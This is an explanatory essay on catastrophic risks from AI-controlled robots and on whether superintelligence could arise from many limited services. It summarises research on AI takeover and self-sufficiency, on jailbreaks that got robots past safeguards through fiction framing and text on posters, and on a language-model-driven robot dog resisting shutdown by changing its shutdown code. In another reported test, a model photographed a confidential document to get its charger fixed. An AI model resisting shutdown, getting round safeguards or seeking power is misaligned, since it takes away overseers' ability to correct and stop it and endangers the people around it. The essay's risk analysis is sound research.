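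Whether software could seize power is more contested. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that software could do so even if each system were only as capable as a human. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a similar number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison holds only if the copies share a hostile goal and coordinate. Duplicated work could also make them much less productive than the same number of people.

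The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in the newsletter Understanding AI that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Lee's proposed defence, "physicalism", is to keep humans in control of the physical world. That would mean protecting power plants and factories from hacking and being cautious about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones.

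Whether software needs a body depends mainly on whether people would do the work for it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when OpenAI turned off its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, although the model had only been flattering them and wasn't trying to recruit anyone. Another language model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that software can get people to act, but complaining online and turning up to a parade took little effort, and neither required anyone to keep a secret.

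Secrecy gets harder as the number of helpers grows. If each helper has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 36% with 20 helpers (0.95^20) and about 0.6% with 100. The 5% figure is invented, and an AI could improve its odds by choosing its helpers carefully or hiding the purpose of their work. Still, robots could matter to a seizure of power even if they aren't necessary, because each job a robot takes over means one fewer person who might refuse or talk.

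Extinction is harder to achieve than a seizure of power. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult but possible. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and conceal its actions, and carry on without human support. It would need to carry on alone because some people would survive the collapse of society, and killing them would take further work.

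Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once humans had lost control, an AI could wait as long as it liked before doing anything else, because humans would probably never regain control. Ajeya Cotra similarly argues in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last human, or they would doom themselves too, but that they might take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical jobs.

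Gil's test is whether the species survives, which doesn't cover this outcome. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future while people stayed alive to run power stations under an AI's orders. The lack of robots is therefore a good reason to doubt that software could soon exterminate everyone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take over.

### Running the world without people

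Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with all their supporting machinery, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power plants.

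AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. Advanced chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience. An AI could practise the work first, but people would notice an AI running its own electric grid much more easily than they would detect a hidden goal. This dependence on people would deter only an AI whose long-term goals gave it a reason to survive.

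Different parts of the supply chain would also fail at different times. Power stations would need fuel and repairs long before most chips wore out, and without human users, many chips would be idle and available as spares. An AI would therefore need enough machines to keep some power flowing from the first day, and good reason to think it could rebuild the rest, including chip factories, within a few years. This threshold for survival is lower than full self-sufficiency, but still far beyond anything that exists.

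Forecasts of when AI could manage without people differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's pessimism comes largely from watching robots reach the market. Six years earlier, Lee reported on Starship's pavement delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still haven't. A humanoid robot is no use if an elbow motor wears out after a week, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee also suspects that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines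 and textbooks intact.

Cotra thinks control software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. Companies have a strong incentive to train AI on the jobs that limit chip production, and more capable systems could learn unfamiliar jobs by reading and experimenting. Cotra sees a separate route, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

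The number of people AI depends on may be a more useful measure than the date when AI no longer needs anyone. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. If that fell to thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or defectors could be enough to keep a hostile AI running. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. Nobody has mapped the whole supply chain to count these jobs.

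### The industrial explosion

Replacing tens of millions of workers would take an enormous number of robots, so it matters how quickly factories could make them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought analysed this in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, they argue that human labour has been the main limit on rapid industrial growth. If AI and robots could replace most skilled workers, automated factories could build more factories and robots could assemble more robots, a process Davidson and Hadshar call the industrial explosion.

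If a million robots double in number every year, compounding brings the total to two million after one year, four million after two and about 1.02 billion (1,000,000 × 2^10) after ten. The total counts only working robots, so factories must also replace those that wear out. If half of the first million wore out within a year, factories would have to make 1.5 million new robots that year to reach two million.

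A doubling time of about a year has a basis in economic data. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Combined with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, these tables can be used to calculate the fastest rate at which the economy could reproduce itself. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, partly because extra factories would have no workers. Robots would remove that limit. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

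Binder's longer calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the obstacles one at a time. An economy with a continuous growth rate of *g* per year doubles in 0.693/*g* years, so a rate of 0.59 gives a doubling time of about 1.2 years. The table below uses Binder's rates for factories staffed around the clock that still stop for maintenance. The last column applies each rate to the million robots.

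| Obstacles included | Doubling time | Robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 0.8 years | 4.9 billion |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years | 2.7 billion |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 year | 1.1 billion |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.2 years | 370 million |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 25 million |

The last column assumes robot numbers grow at the same rate as the economy, although they could grow faster at first from a small base. Even so, the obstacles reduce the total by a factor of about 200. Slowing the process a little makes a large difference over a decade, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to manage it.

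The first million robots are also some way off. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The current supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion.

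Some jobs may prove impossible to automate. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This arithmetic is weaker in a case like Lee's Chilean mine, because the freed workers may be in the wrong country and lack the right skills. But people can move and retrain over several years, so this looks more like a delay than a permanent limit. The larger uncertainty is whether full automation, which Binder's calculation assumes, will happen at all.

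### Are robots downstream of superintelligence?

Even if the worst outcomes require robots, planners might not need to treat robots as a separate threat. The "downstream" argument is that a superintelligence would solve robotics itself, so the outcome depends only on whether the superintelligence is safe.

Binder gives a strong version of this argument without assuming superintelligence. An AI that could do every remote job would have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, the skills needed to operate a machine. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks. On this evidence, skilled physical work depends more on good control than on excellent hands. In a Planned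 Obsolescence post on AI milestones, Cotra similarly expects automated research to come first and to produce systems that can learn robotics, mining and chipmaking from far less data than today's models need.

Benjamin Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching the safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, argue that different physical tasks require different abilities, so robotics is not a single problem that someone could solve. They expect models to acquire these abilities gradually as people train and deploy them in real settings, which gives people a chance to decide what kind of physical AI they want. Even robot models trained on large and varied datasets often fail at unfamiliar manipulation tasks, which supports this view. Coefficient Giving reports that the largest manipulation models use only about 1% of the computing power of leading models in other fields, and that the main shortage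 seems to be data. Progress will be gradual if that data has to come from robots at work, but better simulation could speed it up considerably.

The reply is convincing for the years before superintelligence. It is less convincing afterwards, because a system that could learn a new skill from a handful of examples wouldn't need a long transition. But it would still need machines, and even with a perfect robot design, somebody has to build the factories and the gears. A new superintelligence would therefore at first have to work with whatever robots people had already made. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots there will be for it to control. People will decide how many there are, and how easily anyone can take them over, before the superintelligence exists.

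Binder doubts that people could choose to stop the robot build-out. If one state banned the robots, they would be built in a neighboring state, and a country that gave them up would fall behind its rivals. This is a serious objection to a ban, but a weaker one to measures such as protecting robots against hijacking, which would cost a manufacturer much less than leaving the market.

Alt and colleagues say they would no longer think advanced robots needed their own model-level safety methods if strong physical skills emerged in models trained only on text. They would still want ways to monitor robots and to specify safe behaviour in the physical world.

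The downstream argument is weakest when the danger comes from the robots' owners. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival, and Binder expects military power to follow. Its government would also depend less on its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, so it could ignore them more easily, as rulers funded by oil already can. Making the superintelligence obedient would not remove this danger, because the robots would be doing what their owners wanted.

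## How robots change the analysis

A robot can hurt someone without a superintelligence controlling it. Robots with fairly ordinary abilities are already entering homes, hospitals and warehouses, long before anyone could build the robot economy that a hostile AI would need to survive without people. These robots would need little separate attention if the safeguards that companies developed for chatbots also worked on them. Whether those safeguards work depends partly on how a modern robot turns an instruction into movement.

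### From camera image to motor command

For decades, engineers programmed each robot for one narrow job, such as welding a particular seam. A robot foundation model is a foundation model adapted to control robots across many tasks. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements.

Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet to answer questions about pictures. It can already, to some extent, recognize a mug and interpret a phrase like "next to the sink". Like a chatbot, it produces its answers as a series of tokens, the small units into which it divides text.

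The model then needs a way to express movement. One method is to reuse tokens that rarely appear in text. Suppose a gripper can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step. Developers can divide this 10-centimetre range into 256 slots, each about 0.4 millimetres wide, and assign a rare token to each slot. One token might mean "stay still" and another "move 2.8 centimetres to the right". For a simple arm, seven tokens make a complete command: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

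To teach the model which tokens to produce, people operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the instruction, the camera images and every movement. The model learns to predict the operator's next movement, much as it once learned to predict the next word. When it runs a robot, it produces a command from the latest image, the motors carry it out, and the camera supplies a new image.

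Some developers add a separate module for movement, called an action expert. Alt and colleagues give the example of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, whose action expert generates a short stretch of movement at once instead of choosing it token by token. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in stages until they describe a smooth motion. π0.5 can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never encountered. Alt and colleagues attribute this largely to its mixed training data, which included recordings from many different robots, images from the web and hand-written labels for the parts of each task.

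Many robots also divide the work between two models, which *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) calls the orchestrator and the executor. The orchestrator is a language model that plans, reasons and deals with people. It might turn "clear the table" into a list of steps, beginning with picking up the mug. The executor, usually a vision-language-action model, turns each step into gripper positions and joint angles. A robot can therefore do harm because its orchestrator chose a bad plan or because its executor carried out a good plan badly.

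### What robots could do by late 2026

General-purpose language models have recently become surprisingly good at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 attempts.

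Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a sudden jump in performance across several benchmarks. The company, which sells robot evaluations, tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models took the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. But robots were still slow, and most of the tasks Playground tracks on real machines remained unsolved.

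Language models' main weakness in controlling robots is fine control of hands and joints. Anthropic found in July that the models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already handle movement. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar result from a simulated contest in October. Four leading language models beat the specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to one specialised system at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

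Specialised models are improving too. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that the new model had a success rate of 93% at closing a toolbox lid and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, while the previous model scored 0% on both tasks.

Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of mixed bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. One model tracked the overall job while another moved the arms and hands. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. If a robot filled one container every ten minutes,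 a 4% failure rate would mean about two failures in an eight-hour shift. Most such failures would be a nuisance rather than a danger, but a factory can tolerate them only if somebody is there to fix them.

These results weaken one argument for treating robots separately. Alt and colleagues expect advanced physical intelligence to have a different architecture from language models and need different safety methods. If general language models keep the lead, much of a robot's judgement will come from the same models that laboratories already test and train for safety. The executor will probably remain different for longer, because a robot catching a falling plate can't wait for a large model in a distant data centre to respond.

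### Why a chatbot's safety training may not carry over

Safety training teaches a chatbot which requests to refuse and which text not to produce, and the chatbot can treat some requests as harmful whoever makes them. For a robot, the same movement can be helpful or harmful depending on what is in the room. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), which presents a paper in *Science Robotics*, gives the example of pouring hot water. Pouring it into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not, even though the instruction and the angle of the kettle might be identical.

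The recordings used to teach robots to move mostly show people completing tasks, so they contain few examples of an operator noticing a danger and declining to continue. Many physical rules, such as not handing somebody a knife blade first, are also so obvious that people rarely write them down. Even if a model has learned such a rule from text, it may fail to apply it when it has to recognise the knife, the hand and the direction of the blade in a blurry image.

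Existing safeguards also often work by reading text. A monitor can check an orchestrator's written plan, but an action expert produces only numbers, so there may be no text showing that the robot is about to hit somebody. Robots also take in text from places a chatbot never sees. Alt and colleagues describe real-world trials in which writing on posters and bags bypassed a robot's language-based safeguards, even under different lighting and from different angles.

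Sharrock and colleagues tested how language models behave under pressures that only a robot would face. They had models control a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms. They led each model to believe that its battery was running out and its charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for a photograph of an open laptop. The screen showed a document about upcoming layoffs that was clearly marked confidential. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the photograph, while GPT-5 withheld it but told the person exactly where to find the laptop.

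Claude described the screen as an email inbox, and Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have understood what it was photographing, so its behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that it stopped respecting confidentiality once it had a body. They also don't report how often this happened or what the models did with a full battery, so the experiment can't show that the pressure made any difference. Poor vision is still a safety problem in a robot, because a model can't follow a rule against sharing secrets if it doesn't recognise them.

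Tests of deliberate misuse give clearer evidence. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers manipulated several AI-controlled robots using only text. The robots rejected openly malicious commands, such as an order to hit someone. When the researchers presented similar requests as fiction, the safeguards failed, and a commercial robot dog identified crowds of people as good places for a bomb. Chatbots have the same weakness, but an attacker using a robot doesn't need another person to act on the answer.

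Newer models resist such tricks much better. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test consists of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. According to 凤凰网科技, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the earlier model that Google used to plan robots' work. This suggests that progress on language models can make robots safer. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200). In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and a company could lock the robot after the first few.

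The *Science Robotics* paper proposes writing explicit rules for the model, adding checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and training on data that includes safety information. Barez wants protection that works even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such zones suit a warehouse, but a robot can't help a patient out of bed without touching the patient. The zones also depend on sensors correctly detecting where people are. Alt and colleagues cite IS-Bench, a household safety test in which requiring models to reason about hazards made them safer but substantially less able to finish their tasks.

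### Safeguards that rely on copying and undoing

Even with a good set of rules, engineers need to test a system before release and limit the damage when it fails. With software, they can often test the system in a copy of its environment or undo its actions after a failure.

A sandbox works well for a program because the program's world consists of data. Engineers can give a coding agent an exact copy of a company's files and let it delete any of them. The nearest equivalent for a robot is a simulator, which has to approximate friction, cloth, spilled liquids and the behaviour of children. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note in *Embodied AI* that researchers still struggle to make models trained in simulation behave as intended outside it, a difficulty known as the reality gap. Alt and colleagues add that models might learn to recognise a simulation and behave better there than in a real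 home.

Recordings of past work are less useful too. If a program sorts customer emails, engineers can run a new version on last month's emails and compare the results. A robot's recording stops being a fair test once the new version acts differently. If the old robot turned left and the new one turns right, no video shows what would have happened next. The recording also contains only what the sensors registered, so if the camera missed a glass door, the test will too. Engineers can stage many ordinary situations in a laboratory, but they can't ethically test how a robot handles boiling water around real toddlers.

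A dry run shows what an action would do before anyone allows it. A program can list the 300 files it is about to delete and wait for approval. A robot can predict where a stack of plates will end up, but the prediction might be wrong, and if the stack is already sliding, there is no time to wait for approval. Afterward, a company can roll back the robot's software to an earlier version, but that doesn't repair broken plates. The rollback can also be slow if the robots are offline, because somebody may have to visit each home or hospital. Keeping every robot connected would avoid those visits, but it would also give hackers a way in.

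The most important difference may be that robots can lack a safe off state. When software behaves strangely, stopping it is usually the cautious choice, even if some customers temporarily lose a service. But if a kitchen robot is carrying a pan of hot oil when a child runs underneath, an emergency switch that cuts all power may make the arm go limp and drop the pan. If the robot freezes with its motors on, the oil stays above the child. The best action is probably to move the pan away and set it down, but that requires the robot to keep seeing, planning and moving just when somebody has decided that it can't be trusted to do so.

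Engineers can prepare for some of these cases. Perlo and colleagues mention a British rule that a drone must be able to return safely to the ground if it loses contact or one of its systems fails. A robot could be built with joints that lock when the power fails and a simple backup controller that puts down whatever the hand is holding. Such fallbacks are easiest to design for a machine with one job. A general household robot might be holding a pan, a baby or a ladder with someone on it, and each needs a different response.

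A robot's attempt to be cautious can go wrong when it misjudges its body. Before Sharrock and colleagues told the models that their robot had wheels, some tried to drive it down stairs. One model then tried to warn people about a staircase by moving closer to photograph it, and drove off the edge.

### Robots that resist a shutdown button

A safe way to stop a robot helps only if the robot lets people use it. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and was told to patrol a room. A large red button in the room would shut the dog down. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes took steps to stay on, for example by changing the shutdown code. It took such steps in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

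With only ten trials, a result of 3 out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the physical dog may have been no more obedient than the simulated one. Explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it. No one has shown that resistance persists on a physical robot after such an instruction.

Researchers disagree about the reasons for shutdown resistance, and most of their evidence comes from tests without robots. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown script up to 97% of the time despite an instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that one model, Grok 4, accounted for most of the problem, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence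 against widespread resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in one of these tests and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt stated that shutdown had priority.

This suggests that the robot dog more likely resisted shutdown to finish its task than to preserve itself. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about hidden goals, but less so for households, because people often give robots vague instructions and won't remember to add that shutdown takes priority.

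The dog could resist shutdown only because its shutdown passed through software that the model could edit. Wiring a shutdown switch directly to the motors is a straightforward fix, although cutting the power could make a robot drop the hot pan. Alt and colleagues worry that robots with capable hands could eventually tamper with their own hardware, including any safety mechanisms inside it. Current robots are far from doing this reliably, so hardware switches should remain useful for years.

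### Ten thousand robots with the same flaw

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots in people's homes, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a dangerous error on a given day. The company should expect an average of 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 dangerous error a day. That average could reflect a steady problem or a disaster, depending on what causes the errors.

If the errors are independent, about 37% of days pass without any, another 37% have exactly one, and the rest have two or more. A day with ten or more would come about once in 25,000 years. But robots that run the same model can share a flaw. If errors came only from a trigger that affects every robot at once, and it occurred on one day in 10,000, the average would still be one error a day, but all 10,000 would happen together about once every 27 years.

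| | Independent errors | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without an error | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of a first year without an error | Practically zero | 96% |
| Errors on a bad day | A handful | 10,000 |

The third row is the most troubling for regulators. If errors were independent, the company would see about 365 incidents in its first year and have plenty to learn from. With a shared trigger, it would most likely see none and might reasonably advertise a perfect safety record. A trial of 100 robots for 100 days would have a 63% chance of revealing at least one independent error, but only a 1% chance of encountering the trigger.

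Possible triggers include a faulty software update, a malicious message sent to the whole fleet, and unusual weather that confuses the cameras. Some could affect systems from more than one company. In the October contest that 新智元 reported, degraded images lowered the scores of all four language models, which came from three companies. A single model can also run very different machines. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the same trained model controlled a humanoid with two kinds of hand and a separate pair of robot arms. Buying robots from several manufacturers therefore doesn't guarantee different behaviour.

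Real fleets will fall between the two columns. Snow doesn't fall everywhere at once, and a company that spots the first hundred failures may be able to stop the other robots in time, if stopping is safe. Updating a few robots at a time would catch many bad updates but wouldn't help with an outside trigger. The company could also run ten unrelated models on 1,000 robots each. If each model had its own trigger with the same daily odds, the average would remain one error a day, but a bad day would bring 1,000 errors instead of 10,000 and come about every three years.

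### Local accidents or a catastrophe?

Alt and colleagues argue that capable robots bring risks that go far beyond immediate injuries and look more like physical versions of the existential risks people associate with advanced language models. They consider the subject important, neglected and tractable, as do Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who launched the Physical AI Safety Institute to bring more researchers into the field.

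Some of the dangers Alt and colleagues describe involve deliberate or accidental large-scale harm, such as terrorists using civilian drones, or an automated laboratory making and releasing a toxic compound. Others develop slowly. As people redesign warehouses, ports and eventually homes around machines, they may lose the practical knowledge to run these places themselves. Alt and colleagues compare this with cities built around cars, which planners have spent decades trying to change. They also expect robots to concentrate wealth, because a fleet requires factories, supply chains and repair services as well as computing power.

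A more moderate view is that one robot's failure is usually local. It injures one person or starts one fire, and the robot can't copy itself to another country in a minute, as a program can. On this view, the risk from robots falls between ordinary product hazards and threats to civilisation. Ordinary product safety doesn't fully cover it, because the harm is immediate, often irreversible and could happen across a whole fleet at once.

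The fleet example supports the moderate view for accidents. If one dangerous error in five killed someone, 2,000 people would die on the bad day, which is severe by OpenAI's standard but far below Chin's threshold for a catastrophe. At the same rate, 15 million robots would have to fail together to kill 3 million people. Fleets of that size are conceivable in the 2030s, but a trigger would have to reach nearly all of the robots before anyone could respond.

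The slow loss of practical knowledge could be much more serious, but it doesn't depend on anything going wrong with a robot. It would probably accompany any successful automation of physical work, and safer robots might speed it up by making people more willing to rely on them. Self-copying robots would certainly be a catastrophic danger, but they could exist only after most of the industrial explosion had happened. The remaining threat is a few people deliberately controlling many robots, who could do enormous damage with machines much less capable than a superintelligence.

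### Coups without soldiers

Someone who wants to seize power by force has to persuade others to take part. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, warn the government or stay in their barracks. Alt and colleagues argue that military robots would weaken this last check on a coup. With enough automation, the number of people who have to agree could fall from thousands to a handful of senior decision-makers.

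Police robots could matter even more after the first few days of a coup. Holding on to power means watching opponents, guarding buildings and breaking up protests, which takes far more people than capturing a palace. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots could combine mass surveillance with the threat of physical violence. They also mention that a coup could involve civilian robots, because whoever controls machines that millions of people depend on has power over those people.

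People would still have to maintain and supply the robots and repair their networks, and those people could refuse. But a mechanics' strike might take weeks to disable a robot force, while a coup can succeed in a couple of days. Robots would have to become far more numerous and reliable. When Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025, armies had not widely used fully autonomous robots in combat. Plotters would face a mostly human army for some time, and partial automation might not be enough if the remaining soldiers could defeat the machines.

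Making military robots obedient wouldn't stop a plotter who controls them. Designers could instead train them to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious soldier might. But someone must decide what counts as illegal, and whoever can update the software can remove the refusal. Robots that can never be overruled would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct their mistakes. Requiring several independent institutions to approve any change to a military robot's basic rules seems more promising, since a plotter would again need the cooperation of people who could refuse.

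This danger from robots most deserves to be treated as a catastrophic threat model of its own. It requires neither a misaligned system nor superhuman intelligence. It would remain even if developers made software superintelligence safe, because the plotters could act before the superintelligence existed or could be the people in charge of it.

### Where the law falls short

Perlo and colleagues examined how well existing policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom cover the risks from robots. They found the best coverage for physical injury and the misuse of data. They found a significant lack of rules on lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power, for traditional robots, self-driving cars and software agents alike.

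The first gap Perlo and colleagues identify is in certification. The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, requires that a machine not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This makes sense for a robot arm in a factory, but a general household robot is marketed on its ability to do tasks that nobody defined in advance. Product-testing laboratories know how to check materials and locking mechanisms, but Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect them to assess a robot's judgement. They recommend that governments require safety evaluations before public use, but few suitable tests exist and it isn't clear which regulator would run them.

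Rules for monitoring robots after sale are also vague. Perlo and colleagues object that the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep safety records for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. This is a minor problem, since a company could comply with both by keeping the records for a year. The regulation's requirement that people be able to correct a machine at all times is a harder problem. For a robot that acts on its own, this could mean steering it in real time, updating its software later or something else, and the regulation doesn't specify who should monitor the robot.

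Responsibility for injuries is easier to assign for self-driving cars than for household robots. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. A household robot might have a body from one company, a model from another and updates from a third, and its owner might have given it a foolish instruction. Barez notes that liability laws remain untested in such cases, and expects companies to put speed ahead of safety until regulators decide who pays.

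Perlo and colleagues deliberately concentrate on civilian robots, so they say little about the armies and police forces that would matter most in a coup. Certifying robots one at a time would miss the risk of many failing at once, because a robot can pass every individual test and still share a hidden flaw with 10,000 others. Regulators could instead set conditions for whole fleets, such as gradual updates, a limit on how many robots in one city may run the same model, and a tested way to stop them all safely.

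## Whether general intelligence could arise from many limited agents

Superintelligence could first arise in a group of programs, none of which is superintelligent alone. An aircraft company can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone, and many limited programs might together have general ability in the same way. This would complicate safety work, because developers mostly train and test one model at a time. Every program in a network could pass its tests while the network as a whole had abilities nobody had checked.

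In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people would build general ability out of many separate services, and that this would be safer than building one general agent. In 2025, a group at Google DeepMind warned that such a system might form without anyone deciding to build it.

### Drexler's AI services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how companies already make AI products. Developers choose a task, train a system to do it, test it and release it as a service. Each service does a limited job with limited time and resources. A translation service might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and law, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Acquiring money or avoiding shutdown wouldn't help it translate the text.

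The model's account of recursive improvement needs only two premises: AI gradually automates human tasks, and AI development consists of human tasks. If both are true, AI will gradually automate its own development. One service might search for better training methods while others design chips, write tests or ask customers what they need. Progress in each would speed up the rest, and none would have to rewrite itself. On this view, AI development might produce a general agent that keeps modifying itself, but doesn't require one.

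In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, general ability comes from services that make new services. Suppose a shipping firm wants to predict ice damage to its hulls and no existing service can do it. One service could interview the firm, another could gather data, a third could train a predictive model, and a fourth could try to make that model fail. The collection would gain a new ability without any of the four services changing. Drexler intends "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

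The model also relies on separating learning from competence. We may call a child intelligent for learning quickly, or an expert for what they can already do. In people the two go together, but AI developers routinely separate them. A car company can pool the experience of thousands of cars, train a new driving model centrally and send every car a fixed copy. Engineers can test a fixed product before release, whereas an agent that rewrites itself may soon differ from the version they tested. Engineers can also restrict what information each service has and have independent services check one another for mistakes.

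Drexler concluded that there was no compelling practical reason to build an AGI agent, since services could do everything it could do. But he expected people to build one anyway unless something prevented them, because so many want to. He hoped that highly capable services would exist by then and could help contain it. He also warned that services could empower criminals, and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent.

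### Could a single agent do better?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single superhuman system existed. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

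Some work is hard to divide among specialized services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how an idea-understanding service would pass all this to an essay-writing service. People also use much the same memory, language and reasoning for nearly every job. If most services need those faculties, building them once and sharing them takes less work. If the shared system can also learn new tasks quickly, it is the kind of general agent that the services model was supposed to make unnecessary.

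In his summary of the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah noted that in computer vision and language processing, training one network on a whole task had worked better than joining parts that engineers had designed separately. He expected AI services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but thought a single system would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

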